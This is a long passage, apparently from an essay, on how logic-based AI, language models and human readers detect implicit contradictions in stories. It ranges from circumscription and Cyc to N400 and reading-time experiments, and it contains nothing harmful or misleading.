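The strict rule about oars makes this a contradiction, which seems too harsh, because Ruth could have paddled with a plank. If the rule about oars is also a default, sentence 3 blocks it and the contradiction disappears. Sentence 3 would also block any other default that implied she had stayed behind. The narrator's mention of the blossom likewise blocks the default about October trees. A program with only strict rules would therefore report errors in good stories, while one with only defaults would never report a clash between a default and a stated fact.

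Another difficulty arises if both rules are defaults. After sentence 2, Reiter's logic allows two sets of conclusions, one in which Ruth crosses and one in which she doesn't, unless somebody specifies that the missing oars matter more.

McCarthy's own proposal was *circumscription*. The reasoner assumes that the only things with some property are those that the known facts require to have it. Let P be the property, let A be the facts about it, and let A(Φ) be the same facts with another property Φ in place of P. Circumscription then adds, for any Φ,

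A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

If a property Φ fits all the facts about P, and everything with Φ also has P, then only things with Φ have P. Let P be the property of preventing the use of the boat. If the facts don't require anything to prevent it, a Φ that nothing has fits them, and the formula implies that nothing prevents the boat's use. If the text mentions a disabling leak, that Φ no longer fits, and we can conclude at most that the leak is the only thing preventing the boat's use.

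This rules out the sea monster without naming it. But as McCarthy acknowledged, it requires treating "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of thing, so that one can ask whether the missing oars are all that is wrong. He thought ordinary language gave this some support, since people do say that there is something wrong with a boat.

McCarthy considered using probabilities instead but rejected the idea. He argued that people think of the normal situation first and usually don't consider a bridge or a sea monster at all, let alone how likely one is.

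He added that circumscription works differently in puzzles and in life. Puzzles follow the convention that nothing relevant exists beyond what they mention or imply. Someone who met six real people by a real river would only be guessing that there was no bridge. Stories are somewhere in between. Viewers of *Citizen Kane* guess that Kane dies alone, and Raymond's later remark gives them a reason to withdraw the guess. Film-makers can rely on viewers to make such guesses and then surprise them.

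The formal methods also had difficulty with a very short story that Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in the 1980s. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then fires it at Fred. Readers conclude that Fred dies. To reach this conclusion formally, one might assume that as few things as possible change without a stated reason. But two outcomes fit this assumption equally well. Either the gun stays loaded and Fred dies, or the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Both involve equally few changes, so the method doesn't imply that Fred dies. Later logics avoided this result by accounting for what causes a change.

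Marvin Minsky, another founder of artificial intelligence, argued that logic was unsuitable for common sense even in its non-monotonic forms, according to McCarthy's draft *A Bird Can Fly* (1982). His example was that birds can fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and whatever other exceptions anyone might think of. McCarthy wrote the draft to take up this challenge with circumscription. Defaults meet it in the narrow sense that the rule about birds doesn't have to mention the exceptions, but somebody still has to supply the knowledge that ostriches and dead birds don't fly.

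### From piggy banks to Cyc

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes pure default reasoning, which uses only the premises it starts with, from commonsense reasoning, which also draws on broad knowledge of the world. A reader who learns that John put his hand in a fire needs commonsense reasoning to conclude that it hurt him.

In his 1972 doctoral thesis at MIT, Edward Charniak tried to work out this knowledge for children's stories, and he devoted a chapter to piggy banks. Minsky later discussed a story of the kind Charniak studied. Jane is invited to Jack's birthday party and wonders whether he would like a kite. She shakes her piggy bank, and it makes no sound. A child can see that Jane has a problem, although the story doesn't mention presents, money or shops. In Charniak's model, a topic such as piggy banks activated small routines, which he called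 demons, that waited for later sentences they could explain. He assumed that the English sentences had already been translated into a formal language.

Writing a separate set of routines for every household object would take an enormous amount of work. In *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977), Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed a larger unit, the *script*, which is a standard sequence of events with roles and props. In the restaurant script, a customer comes in, sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. If John orders lobster in a story and then pays the bill, the script supplies the unstated fact that he ate it.

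A script helps detect errors because it gives an order of events to compare with the story. For example, paying before getting a menu is odd, though only in some restaurants. Scripts help much less with the events that make a story worth telling, such as a dying millionaire dropping a glass ball, which no reader has a script for.

The most ambitious attempt to write down background knowledge was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984. His team wrote general knowledge in a formal language, mostly by hand, including facts too obvious for an encyclopaedia. An early estimate was that 250,000 rules might be enough. By 2017, Cyc held about 24.5 million statements and had taken more than a thousand person-years of work.

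Cyc achieved more than its reputation suggests. In an early demonstration, it answered a request for a picture of someone smiling with one captioned as a man helping his daughter take her first steps. It made the match using the knowledge that parents love their children and are happy when they succeed, and that happy people smile. It later helped researchers at an American hospital find patients for medical studies. In 2019 Lenat described it reasoning about *Romeo and Juliet*, including what Juliet expects when she drinks the potion, although people first had to translate the plot into Cyc's formal language.

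Lenat's team divided Cyc's statements into *microtheories*, which suit fiction well. Each microtheory had to be internally consistent, but two could contradict each other, so vampires can exist in a microtheory about Dracula and not in one about biology. But somebody still has to decide which ordinary facts the Dracula microtheory inherits, and Friend doubts that any single finite rule could settle that. Lenat also hoped that Cyc would soon know enough to learn the rest by reading, which never happened on the scale he wanted.

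In a much smaller project, *Identifying Plot Holes in Narrative Stories by Simulating Events*, Aron Davids (2022) applied epistemic logic, which represents who knows what, directly to plot holes. As Sclar and colleagues note, his method needs the story's events in a structured form, so it can't take just any story as written.

To enter the Rosebud scene in a logic of this kind, someone would have to record that Kane speaks and list everyone who hears him. Whether the scene has a plot hole then depends on whether Raymond is on the list. The logic can then derive any contradiction, but the person who wrote the list has already decided whether Raymond hears Kane, which is what viewers disagree about.

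*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) gives language models a similar task with ordinary prose. A story counts as faulty if a character states or acts on information they are "highly unlikely" to have at that point. A footnote to a related task makes an exception for characters with magic or a mind-reading device. The phrase "highly unlikely" allows for other exceptions, such as eavesdropping and lucky guesses, without listing them.

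### Is know-how a list of statements?

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that projects like these would fail however many facts people typed in. In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, he asked whether the waitress in the restaurant script was wearing clothes when she came to the table, whether she walked forwards or backwards, and whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. Anyone who has been to a restaurant can answer at once, though nobody has memorised the answers. An implicit contradiction in a story could depend on any one of them.

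Someone could add these facts to the script. Dreyfus objected that a stored fact is useful only to someone who can tell when it is relevant. If a stored rule decides that, the program needs another rule to decide when the first is relevant, and so on. He argued that people avoid this regress because their understanding of restaurants consists largely of skills, such as sitting on chairs, dealing with waiters and holding a fork. These skills make some things stand out and others not.

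John Searle reached a similar conclusion from the meaning of sentences. In "Literal Meaning" (1978), he imagines ordering a hamburger. The waiter brings one in a block of plastic so hard that it takes a jackhammer to open. Has he done what the customer asked? Surely not, although the customer never mentioned plastic. The argument, which he completed in *Intentionality* (1983), goes roughly as follows:

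1. The words of an order determine what would satisfy it only against some background assumptions.
2. We can put any one of these assumptions into words.
3. Those words also depend on background assumptions.
4. So we can never put the whole background into words, and what lies at the bottom of it is a set of abilities.

The first three steps are hard to deny, and amount to the qualification problem as it appears in ordinary conversation. The fourth is more doubtful, because the first three show that no list of statements is complete, and an endless supply of statements isn't a skill. Searle supports the fourth step with examples such as skiing. A beginner follows instructions about bending the knees, and an expert no longer thinks about them. Searle says the instructions become irrelevant to the expert, but a critic could say that the expert still follows them unconsciously. The example alone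 doesn't show which is right.

Another reply is that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for them to ride. This may be correct, but it doesn't help anyone write the knowledge down, because the fact could be one that a person can express only by getting on a bicycle and saying "like this".

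The argument also matters less for contradictions in stories than for intelligence in general. When readers point out an implicit contradiction, they can usually state the premise they relied on, even if they had never put it into words before. The contradiction about the blossom depends on a single statement about trees in October. Nobody needs to have stored that statement in advance if a person or program can produce it when needed.

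Language models can produce such statements without being given a list like Cyc's. They learned from text, and their knowledge is spread over billions of numbers. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) reports that language models have done much better than logical formalisations on tests of commonsense reasoning, and concludes that common sense is easier to learn from data than to formalise.

This supports part of Dreyfus's case, since an approach that doesn't start from explicit rules did better than the one he criticised. It counts against the stronger claim that a system needs a human body and human skills to tell whether customers eat with their ears. But a model's success doesn't show whether the knowledge in its numbers is a vast set of implicit statements or something more like a skill.

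Language models have also made it easier to write rules for formal systems. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) use a language model to translate problems into answer set programming, a logical language that can express default rules and exceptions. The model then corrects its program over several rounds. On problems that need defaults, this method did much better than similar systems using a logic without defaults, and the corrections largely replaced handwritten knowledge about each subject.

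*Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) describes a system that learns commonsense rules from stories. A language model translates a story and a question into logic, and a reasoner tries to answer the question. If the answer is wrong, another component looks for a rule that would have produced the right one. People can read and correct these rules, unlike the numbers inside a language model. But the system learns only the rules needed to answer the questions it is given.

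### Should anyone set limits?

Even if nobody can list the background knowledge, it might be possible to limit which parts count. Computational linguists argued about this in 2005 and 2006, when tests of textual entailment were new. In the first of these tests, people used whatever they knew to judge whether one short text supported another.

Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch (2005) asked in the title of a paper whether such inferences could be "defined or circumscribed". By "circumscribed" they meant given limits, not McCarthy's technique. They distinguished several sources of inference. Some conclusions follow from what the words mean, and others from what a word or construction takes for granted. "Ann managed to open the door" implies both that she opened it and that it took some effort. Other conclusions depend on how people talk. If we hear that some of the guests left,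 we assume that some stayed. The last source, world knowledge, was the hardest to define. They found pairs in the test that didn't seem to fit any of these groups, and wanted new examples that targeted particular kinds of inference.

Christopher Manning objected in 2006 that these inferences were hard to set limits on but easy for people to recognise, and that useful programs would need all of them. For example, if a customer writes that a music player keeps skipping during playback, a help desk should conclude that the customer has managed to set it up. In an April 2006 talk for Stanford's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision*, he described the task as drawing conclusions "as a human would", with any common sense that this required. A program given a report that Romano Prodi had met George Bush to discuss abolishing farm subsidies in Europe and the US should conclude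 that the US had farm subsidies.

Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen answered in a paper whose title begins "Circumscribing Is Not Excluding". They wanted the test makers to mark where an inference depended on world knowledge, not to keep that knowledge out of the tests.

Manning's approach is better for deciding whether something is an error. A reader who notices the blossom doesn't need to know whether the clash comes from botany or from the word "October". But labels help when readers disagree, because they show what the disagreement is about. The two ideas can be combined, as de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning did in their 2008 study of contradictions.

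Korman, Mack and colleagues show in *Defining Textual Entailment* that the usual definition of textual entailment, which relies on what a typical reader would conclude, is too broad. From the sentence "All your base are belong to us", most people would infer that the writer isn't a native speaker of English, but that isn't part of what the sentence means. Korman and colleagues therefore require the reader to draw the inference from what the text asserts, and they ask what a reader would be justified in inferring rather than what a reader would infer.

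The word "justified" excludes prejudiced inferences, even when they are common in the community a story comes from. Most of the neighbours in Kurt's town might infer that Shlomi is the lesser man, but they wouldn't be justified in doing so. The word also excludes widespread factual mistakes if a justified belief has to fit the available evidence. It doesn't specify which beliefs are justified, so people still have to judge each case.

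### Asking models for the missing premises

Researchers have recently tried having language models write out the premises that a text leaves unstated. Much of this work concerns *enthymemes*, arguments with a missing premise or conclusion. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), the task is to find unstated material Δ that, together with the stated premises P, logically entails the conclusion c. For an implicit contradiction, Δ would instead have to make the story's statements inconsistent.

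This check is easy to pass, because adding "if P, then c" completes any argument, however silly. The paper therefore treats logical entailment only as a mechanical check for completeness and uses known patterns of argument to limit what an annotator may add.

The task is also easier in a small artificial world. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of reasoning from evidence to explanations, includes prompts that give a model a short theory and ask for the single missing fact that would make a claim provable. A computer can check every answer, but no such check exists for the missing facts in a novel.

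In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) used two-part stories as well as arguments. In one story, Jane is a professor who teaches piano, and she spends the morning drinking coffee and reading a book. The assumption that connects the two parts is that none of her students had a lesson that day. Feng and Hunter gave DeepSeek v3.2 both parts of each item, and the model generated one, two or three steps to connect them. Other programs then translated everything into logic, treated phrases as the same if they were similar enough, and checked whether the second part followed.

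The table gives the percentage of cases in which the system correctly found that it did.

| Missing premises supplied | Stories | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 27.6 |
| The premise from the original test | 52.0 | 29.2 |
| One step written by the model | 62.4 | 48.0 |
| Three steps written by the model | 71.6 | 56.0 |

The premises in the second row hardly helped, which is surprising because they were the correct answers in the original tests. The most likely explanation is that a premise that works for a human reader doesn't always work for this system, which needs obvious steps spelled out, such as that a teacher without lessons has a free morning. The model's extra steps may also have used wording closer to the conclusion. The scores therefore measure how well the premises work in this system, and nobody rated whether they were true. The test also used a fixed set of premises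 and didn't evaluate free generation.

Feng and Hunter's second study, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), is closer to the subject of contradictions. It used 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts, divided equally into pairs where one statement supported the other, pairs where one opposed the other, and unrelated pairs. Without added premises, the system classified 42.6 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. With four steps from the model, it reached 55.5 per cent. The share of opposed pairs it found rose from 31 to 52 per cent over the full five steps.

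But the model already had the right answer when it wrote the premises, because it was told to explain why two statements conflicted. It wrote nothing for the unrelated pairs. A reader looking for plot holes isn't told which statements conflict. A premise can also fill a gap without being very convincing. To get from "landfills produce a lot of odor" to "landfills are bad for handling our trash", the model began with the claim that odor indicates poor decomposition, but waste that is decomposing well can smell terrible.

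Other researchers have measured completeness by comparing a model's output with a reference list. They study software, where an unstated assumption can cause an expensive fault. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) has models list the assumptions behind generated code, using 180 tasks with 676 known assumptions. GPT-4o found 90.5 per cent of them, and 86.4 per cent of what it listed was correct, but it had also written the reference list. Two open models that had no part in writing the list found 73 to 75 per cent, and about 80 per cent of what they listed was correct. In *HiddenLens* (2026), a system for finding hidden assumptions in software requirements scored 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of assumptions found with the share of listed assumptions that were correct.

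These figures are respectable, but a reference list for software is bound to be shorter than one for a story. Programmers care about assumptions that could break the program, such as whether a list can be empty, and have no reason to record basic facts about people, such as that the user has a head.

The study closest to ordinary stories is *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026). Models read short descriptions of everyday situations and wrote out the explicit and implicit facts as simple relations between two things. People then removed the relations they thought were wrong and added any that were missing. They removed 3.3 to 14.1 per cent, depending on the model and the set of descriptions, and implicit relations that the model had invented were rare. But they added a median of 6 to 16 relations.

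The models were mostly correct but clearly incomplete. People and models also disagreed about what a text leaves unstated. The models tended to count something as explicit only if the text contained nearly the same words, while people also counted paraphrases. The additions don't show how much was missing in total, because they include only what these people thought of, and someone like McCarthy's awkward puzzle-solver could have kept adding more.

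## How do human readers notice that something does not fit?

Readers who stop at the blossom near Flanders do so because the relevant fact about trees comes to mind when they reach the word "blooming", without a deliberate search. If it doesn't come to mind, they read on. Psychologists have studied this process mainly by timing how long people take over a sentence, tracking their eye movements, or recording the electrical activity of their brains. These methods detect reactions that people couldn't report, but a delay shows only that something was hard to take in, not that the reader thought it was a mistake.

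### Turtles on a log

Readers soon forget the exact wording of a text but keep a *situation model*, a mental picture of the people, places and events it describes. *The accessibility of spatial information* (Stiegler, 2007) describes early evidence for this from 1972. John Bransford and two colleagues had people read that three turtles rested on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. Later, people wrongly recognised a sentence in which the fish swam beneath *it*, the log. Anything that swims under turtles on a log also swims under the log, so the two sentences describe the same scene. When the turtles were *beside* the log, the two wordings described different scenes, and people could tell them apart.

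Readers also keep track of things that the text has stopped mentioning. In a 1987 experiment by Arthur Glenberg and colleagues, people read about a man called John who either put on or took off his sweatshirt before jogging. A little later, they recognised the word "sweatshirt" faster if he had put it on, although the text never stated that he was still wearing it. People assume without effort that such things stay the same, whereas early programs needed long lists of rules to do this.

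Readers can hold only a small part of a story in mind at once, so they have to retrieve the rest from memory when they need it. In Stiegler's experiments, an object was no longer active in readers' minds after several sentences about other matters. A single sentence that recalled the earlier context brought the object back to mind, even if the character had since gone somewhere else.

Many psychologists call this process *resonance*. In the RI-Val model, which *Validation of illustrated texts* summarises, the words someone is reading activate related memories from earlier in the text or from general knowledge. The reader then links the new information to these memories and checks whether the two match. All of this happens without deliberate effort. In the blossom scene, "blooming" would bring spring to mind, which doesn't match the October of the opening.

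*Knowledge revision processes during reading* explains that resonance can bring outdated or mistaken memories to mind, as well as accurate ones, if they overlap with the text.

When something does not fit, readers sometimes change their mental model rather than doubt the text. The Psychonomic Society's *When the cat barks and the guitar has a bow* gives the example of a flamenco musician whose instrument is made of maple wood. Most people picture a guitar. If the sentence continues "with a matching bow", they have to replace the guitar with something like a violin, but the text is not wrong, because the guitar was only their default assumption.

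### The thief whose friend lost his job

Readers use background knowledge early, as their inferences about characters' feelings show. Friend describes three experiments that Morton Ann Gernsbacher and colleagues published in 1992. In one story, Tom visits the shop where his friend Joe works and steals money from the till. Later he learns that the shop has fired Joe over the missing money. The story doesn't mention how Tom feels.

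In two of the experiments, people then read a sentence about how long it would take for Tom's guilt, pride or shyness to subside. They read it faster when the word was "guilt". They may have already imagined Tom feeling guilty, or they may have worked it out only when they read that sentence. The third experiment therefore replaced the sentence with a single word, which people read aloud as fast as they could. They were slower when the word didn't match the emotion that the story implied, even though they didn't need to understand the story to pronounce the word. This suggests that they had inferred Tom's guilt while reading the story.

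In 1994 Gernsbacher and two other colleagues repeated the first two experiments and got the same results, for places as well as emotions. The pattern was the same for skilled and unskilled readers, and for people with more and less empathy. The researchers concluded that familiar knowledge mattered more for these inferences than ability did.

Guilt is central to Tom's story, though, and anyone retelling the story would probably mention it. The experiments don't show that readers also infer minor details, such as whether Tom has a beard.

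### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

In the 1990s the psychologists Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien developed what became the standard way to study inconsistencies within a story. One of their passages describes a woman called Mary as either a strict vegetarian or a lover of junk food, depending on the version. After several sentences about other things, she orders a cheeseburger and fries. The final sentences are identical in both versions, so any difference in reading time must come from the earlier description.

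Stafura (2018), in *Impact of Discourse on Incremental Comprehension Processes*, quotes another passage from their 1993 paper. Bill, who likes morning walks, has just turned either 25, and can run three miles with ease, or 81, and hobbles along with a cane. He stops to chat with a neighbour and sees a boy lying in the street. In both versions, he "quickly ran and picked the boy up" and carried him to the kerb.

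People took longer to read both of these sentences about the rescue when Bill was 81. A neutral version, which didn't describe him either way, took no longer than the version with the fit young man, so the description of the frail old man was slowing people down, rather than the fit description speeding them up. It slowed them down even though they were no longer thinking about it when they reached the rescue. Many later experiments have found the same effect.

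The delay shows that the description came back to mind and that readers registered a poor fit, but not that they found a contradiction. Frail people sometimes run in an emergency, and vegetarians sometimes give in and eat a cheeseburger. A reader who is impressed by Bill may slow down as much as one who thinks the author has forgotten Bill's age.

In a second experiment, Albrecht and O'Brien asked people to recall the passages. People remembered more of the inconsistent ones, especially the early description and the first sentence that clashed with it. They had apparently gone back over those two parts.

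Readers can notice a contradiction even when other text separates the clashing sentences. In a 2006 eye-tracking study that Stafura describes, Keith Rayner and colleagues put the clashing sentences next to each other, about 50 words apart or about 125 words apart. Readers spent longer on the inconsistent words at every distance, but they were more likely to look back at earlier text only when the sentences were adjacent. According to other research, less skilled readers slow down at nearby clashes but not at distant ones. None of these experiments tested distances close to the hundreds of pages that can separate two clashing facts in a novel.

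Readers also notice a strong contradiction sooner than a weak one. Cook and O'Brien reported in 2014 that readers slowed down at once when a vegetarian ate a cheeseburger, but took longer to react when she ate fish. Many people who call themselves vegetarians eat fish, so eating fish is a contradiction only under a stricter definition of the word.

### One sentence that repairs the story

A bridging assumption can remove the delay. In a 2013 study by Panayiota Kendeou and colleagues, one version of the story about the vegetarian added that her doctor had told her to start eating meat because she wasn't getting enough vitamins. People who read this version got through the sentence about the cheeseburger as quickly as if she had never been a vegetarian.

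The old description stays in memory, however. Kendeou and colleagues also asked people to confirm statements, for example that Mary used to avoid meat. They responded faster after reading that she ordered a cheeseburger than before, so the order had brought her former diet back to mind.

Stafura found further signs of this by recording brain activity as people read passages that were consistent, inconsistent, or inconsistent but explained in one sentence. Both kinds of inconsistent passage differed from the consistent ones in the later part of the brain's response to the critical words. A reader can therefore accept an explanation and still react to the original clash. Measuring delays alone would not have revealed this reaction, because the explanation removes the delays.

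### A peanut in love

The vegetarian's order clashes with something the story stated earlier. Other details clash with general knowledge, such as the fact that yachts don't cry. In *When Peanuts Fall in Love* (2006), Nieuwland and Van Berkum tested whether a story can make people set such knowledge aside. They measured the *N400*, a negative wave in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. The wave is larger when the word is harder to connect with what came before.

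In their first experiment, Dutch students listened to short stories in which a woman talks to either a man or an object. In one, a psychotherapist receives a patient with emotional problems, who is either a sailor or a yacht. The patient cries, she consoles him, and he admits that he is terrified of water. In the opening sentence, "yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor". By the third sentence, the difference between the two words had disappeared. A small effect remained at the verb "consoled", as if listeners expected the yacht to come next and hadn't quite accepted it, but this too had disappeared by the fifth sentence.

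The second experiment reversed the usual result. In one story, a woman sees a peanut singing about a girl he has just met and is clearly crazy about. The story then continues with either "the peanut was in love" or "the peanut was salted". Across 42 listeners and 60 such stories, the ordinary word, such as "salted", produced the larger N400. The listeners were still reacting to words that didn't fit, which answers the objection that they had stopped paying attention to the silly stories.

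Nieuwland and Van Berkum conclude that a story can immediately override even basic knowledge about living and lifeless things. Word association may be a simpler explanation for some of the effect. A passage about singing, a girl and being crazy about her contains many words that people associate with love and none that they associate with salt. Those associations could make "in love" easier to process even if readers don't imagine a peanut with feelings.

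"Salted" also doesn't contradict anything, since a peanut in love could be salted. The N400 measures how well a word fits, not whether the sentences can all be true.

Almost all the listeners said they had imagined cartoon characters, perhaps with arms, legs and a face. One had consistently taken "the peanut" to be a person's nickname, a bridging assumption that removed the clash without requiring magic.

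### Does real-world knowledge still interfere?

Results for longer fantasy stories are less simple. In *Overcoming Violations of Real-World Knowledge in a Fantasy-World Text*, Walsh (2016) ran six experiments with such stories. Impossible events unrelated to the story's fantasy slowed readers down, however many other impossible things had already happened. Events that belonged to the fantasy still disrupted reading if they conflicted with the nearby text. When they conflicted with the wider story instead, readers read the sentence at normal speed but slowed down on the next one. Readers of fantasy therefore keep checking events against reality but make exceptions for particular things, much as Friend would expect.

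Readers accept impossible events more easily when they know the character. In an experiment mentioned in *Children's and adults' use of fictional discourse and semantic knowledge for prediction* (Lee, Chambers and colleagues, 2022), adults took longer to read about Superman dying from a gunshot than about bullets bouncing off his chest. Readers need more preparation when the characters are unfamiliar. In *Competing Activation During Fantasy Text Comprehension*, O'Brien, Cook and Creer (2018) found that alerting readers to the fantasy setting wasn't enough, and that the story had to describe it in some detail before impossible events stopped causing difficulty.

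Age also makes a difference. Lee and colleagues told people about Chloe the fairy, who snacks on snow instead of cake. They tracked where people looked on a screen showing snow and cake as they heard that Chloe was eating something. Seven-year-olds were worse than adults at ignoring what people normally eat. Children that age know that fairies do odd things, but that knowledge didn't help them quickly enough.

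Most of these stories indicate which facts the reader should drop, but dreams don't, because anything may happen in them, including ordinary events. Jiang and Filik (2025), in *Expecting the unexpected*, asked 52 people to complete sentences about what someone had done or dreamt. When the events were real, 96 per cent of the completions were highly plausible. For dreams, one completion had the dreamer washing her hair in ink, but 85 per cent were still highly plausible.

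In a second experiment, 104 students read similar sentences one word at a time. In one of them, Mary buys meat and vegetables and puts them in either the refrigerator or the wardrobe "after she went back home". Shortly after the critical word, people read more slowly when the food went into the wardrobe, whether or not Mary was dreaming. By the last word of the sentence, the difference in reading time depended on whether she was dreaming. The table gives the average reading times in milliseconds for the last word across all the sentences.

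| | Ordinary event | Odd event |
|---|---|---|
| Something that really happened | 319 | 330 |
| Something in a dream | 336 | 322 |

The differences are small. The reversal came mainly from the ordinary events, which took longer to read in a dream than in real life, while the odd events didn't become significantly easier. People usually recount a dream because something strange happened in it, so readers may have been waiting for the strange part. If so, the delay came from a genre convention rather than an inconsistency, since nothing is inconsistent about a dream in which someone puts food in the refrigerator.

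### How many animals did Moses take on the ark?

Readers also miss clashes they know enough to detect. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. About 80 per cent answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*.

In 1991, Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit told participants to watch for distorted questions, but the participants still missed about a third of them. This suggests that they weren't mainly noticing the errors and politely answering the question they thought the speaker meant. Studying the correct facts shortly beforehand made little difference, so forgetting wasn't the main cause either.

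The most likely explanation is that people check only roughly whether things match. Moses and Noah are both old men in the Bible who receive instructions from God, and both have a famous story involving water. When Erickson and Mattson's question named Nixon instead of Moses, the illusion disappeared. The RI-Val model allows for this rough matching because it assumes that readers can compare features without working out how they fit together.

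Ordinary passages can produce the same effect. Stafura gives an example from experiments by Anthony Sanford and colleagues. A report about child abuse cases mentions a trial where the victim received a ten-year sentence. "Trial", "case" and "sentence" all suit the topic, and many readers don't notice that the victim was the one sentenced. When people missed errors of this kind, their N400 was no larger than for a correct sentence, so there was no sign that they had detected the error unconsciously.

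Eye movements give a similar result for mistakes in grammar. In *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, readers who accepted an ungrammatical sentence spent no longer on it overall than on a grammatical one, apart from a delay of about 20 milliseconds at the error. When they rejected the sentence, they spent about three quarters of a second longer on it. This suggests that readers who don't report an error often haven't noticed it, although the study tested grammar rather than plot.

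In a study before the yacht experiment, Nieuwland and Van Berkum replaced a familiar human character with an object partway through a realistic story, and this produced no N400 effect either. They concluded that listeners had briefly failed to notice the switch. The absence of an N400 effect can therefore mean that listeners accepted a talking yacht or that they failed to notice the mismatch. In the yacht experiment, the listeners' reports of cartoon characters are good evidence that they had accepted it.

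For the same reason, a lack of complaints from readers is weak evidence that a story is consistent. The blossom in the refugee scene appears among leaves, mist and an archway of branches, which all suit a country road. Many readers who know when trees flower could still read past the blossom without noticing a problem.

### Which facts do people take into a story?

Reading times show what comes to mind during reading, whereas Weisberg and Goodstein's *What Belongs in a Fictional World?* (2009) asked people directly what they thought was true in a story. As noted earlier, people still accepted the mathematical facts in unrealistic stories but rejected more of the scientific ones. The study also asked about social conventions, such as that it is rude to pick one's nose, and facts that could easily have been otherwise, such as that Washington, D.C., is the capital of the United States. None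 of the facts were relevant to the stories.

People accepted more facts for the more realistic stories, and were more willing to accept facts that could hardly have been different. Even in the least realistic story, they accepted more than a quarter of the social conventions.

Friend takes these results, and those of Gernsbacher and colleagues, as evidence for her view that reality is the default. She also cites a 1998 study by Arthur Graesser and colleagues, who used chapters from Alan Lightman's novel *Einstein's Dreams*. Time works differently in each chapter, and may run backwards, for example, or in a circle. Most readers could tell which conclusions followed in the story when ordinary ideas about time were enough. When the conclusions depended on the strange kind of time, only readers with literary training did better than chance.

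This is expected if readers start from reality and find it hard to set aside. But working out what happens when time runs backwards is also hard whatever one starts from. A fairer test would compare a problem about backwards time with an equally difficult one about ordinary time.

Overall, the evidence supports a modest version of Friend's claim. Readers automatically use what they know about the world, and they keep using most of it when a story contradicts some of it. The stronger version, that *everything* true in reality is true in the story unless the work excludes it, fits the survey less well, because most of the facts that people rejected had nothing to do with the stories. Friend could reply that an unrealistic story makes people unsure how much it excludes, or that people were answering a question they would never normally ask. Either reply may be right, but the survey would still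 do little to support the stronger claim.

The experiments also concern what readers believe, whereas Friend's claim is about what is true. *More than true or false* explains that readers automatically check a text against their beliefs. A false belief can slow them down as easily as a true one. Reading times therefore couldn't show that the Higgs boson gives particles their mass in *Candide*. Friend recognises that how people read doesn't settle how they *should* read. She answers that authors rely on readers to use the real world as background, so readers who didn't would misunderstand them. This argument is persuasive for human guilt and the weight of a golden ball, but less so for facts that neither the author nor the reader could have known.

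Readers also get some of their beliefs about the real world from fiction. In *The Representation of Fictional Information*, people read short stories containing invented facts, and some of these affected their later judgments about the real world. Someone who first heard of Lake Wissota from Jack in *Titanic* may well believe that people were fishing there before 1912, although the lake was created in 1917.

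## Do language models know what is possible, and do they adjust it to the story?

Language models also learn some of their beliefs from fiction. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is This Just Fantasy?* that internet text describes unlikely events more often than they happen, and includes many pages about imaginary worlds. A model trained on this text has to learn which sentences describe the real world.

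But detecting an implicit contradiction takes more than that knowledge. In a story from *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* by Storks, Gao and colleagues (2021), Ann sits in a chair, unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil, opens a book and hears the telephone ring. To notice the contradiction, a reader has to know that an unplugged telephone doesn't ring. The reader also has to keep track of the telephone, which is still unplugged after two sentences about other things. If this were a ghost story in which ghosts make phone calls, the reader would have to set aside that one fact about telephones while keeping most others. A model could have any of these three abilities without the others, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

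### What counts as a world model

In machine learning, a *world model* is usually the part of a system that predicts what will happen next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a conventional world model as identifying which futures are plausible under different actions. Researchers who study language models use the term for something a model may have learned from text. Lepori and colleagues describe it as a set of causal principles that the model encodes and uses to make inferences about the world. They add that a world model must represent how things change and what limits those changes, not just where everything is.

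Correct answers alone don't show that a language model has a world model. Suppose one program has learned that a telephone needs a connection to ring, while another has learned only that "ring" seldom follows "unplugged the telephone". Both would flag Ann's story as odd, because the telephone rings after she unplugs it. But if Ann plugged it back in before it rang, the second program might still flag the story. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the general problem that several internal models can fit the same observations perfectly and still differ on what would have happened otherwise.

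"What if" questions are therefore a better test, provided the model changes only what the question changes. When asked what would have happened if Ann had left the telephone alone, the model shouldn't also move her to another house.

Invented worlds help too, because a model can't just recall a textbook answer. Dong Zhang (2026) designed a test that places Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in several such worlds. In one, F = mv, so force depends on velocity rather than acceleration. Objects there stop as soon as nothing pushes them, and the knights' cups in the medieval tale would have stayed on the table when the Earth stopped turning. The test has separate stages for working out the law, stating it, predicting with it and reviewing the result, which makes it easier to locate an error.

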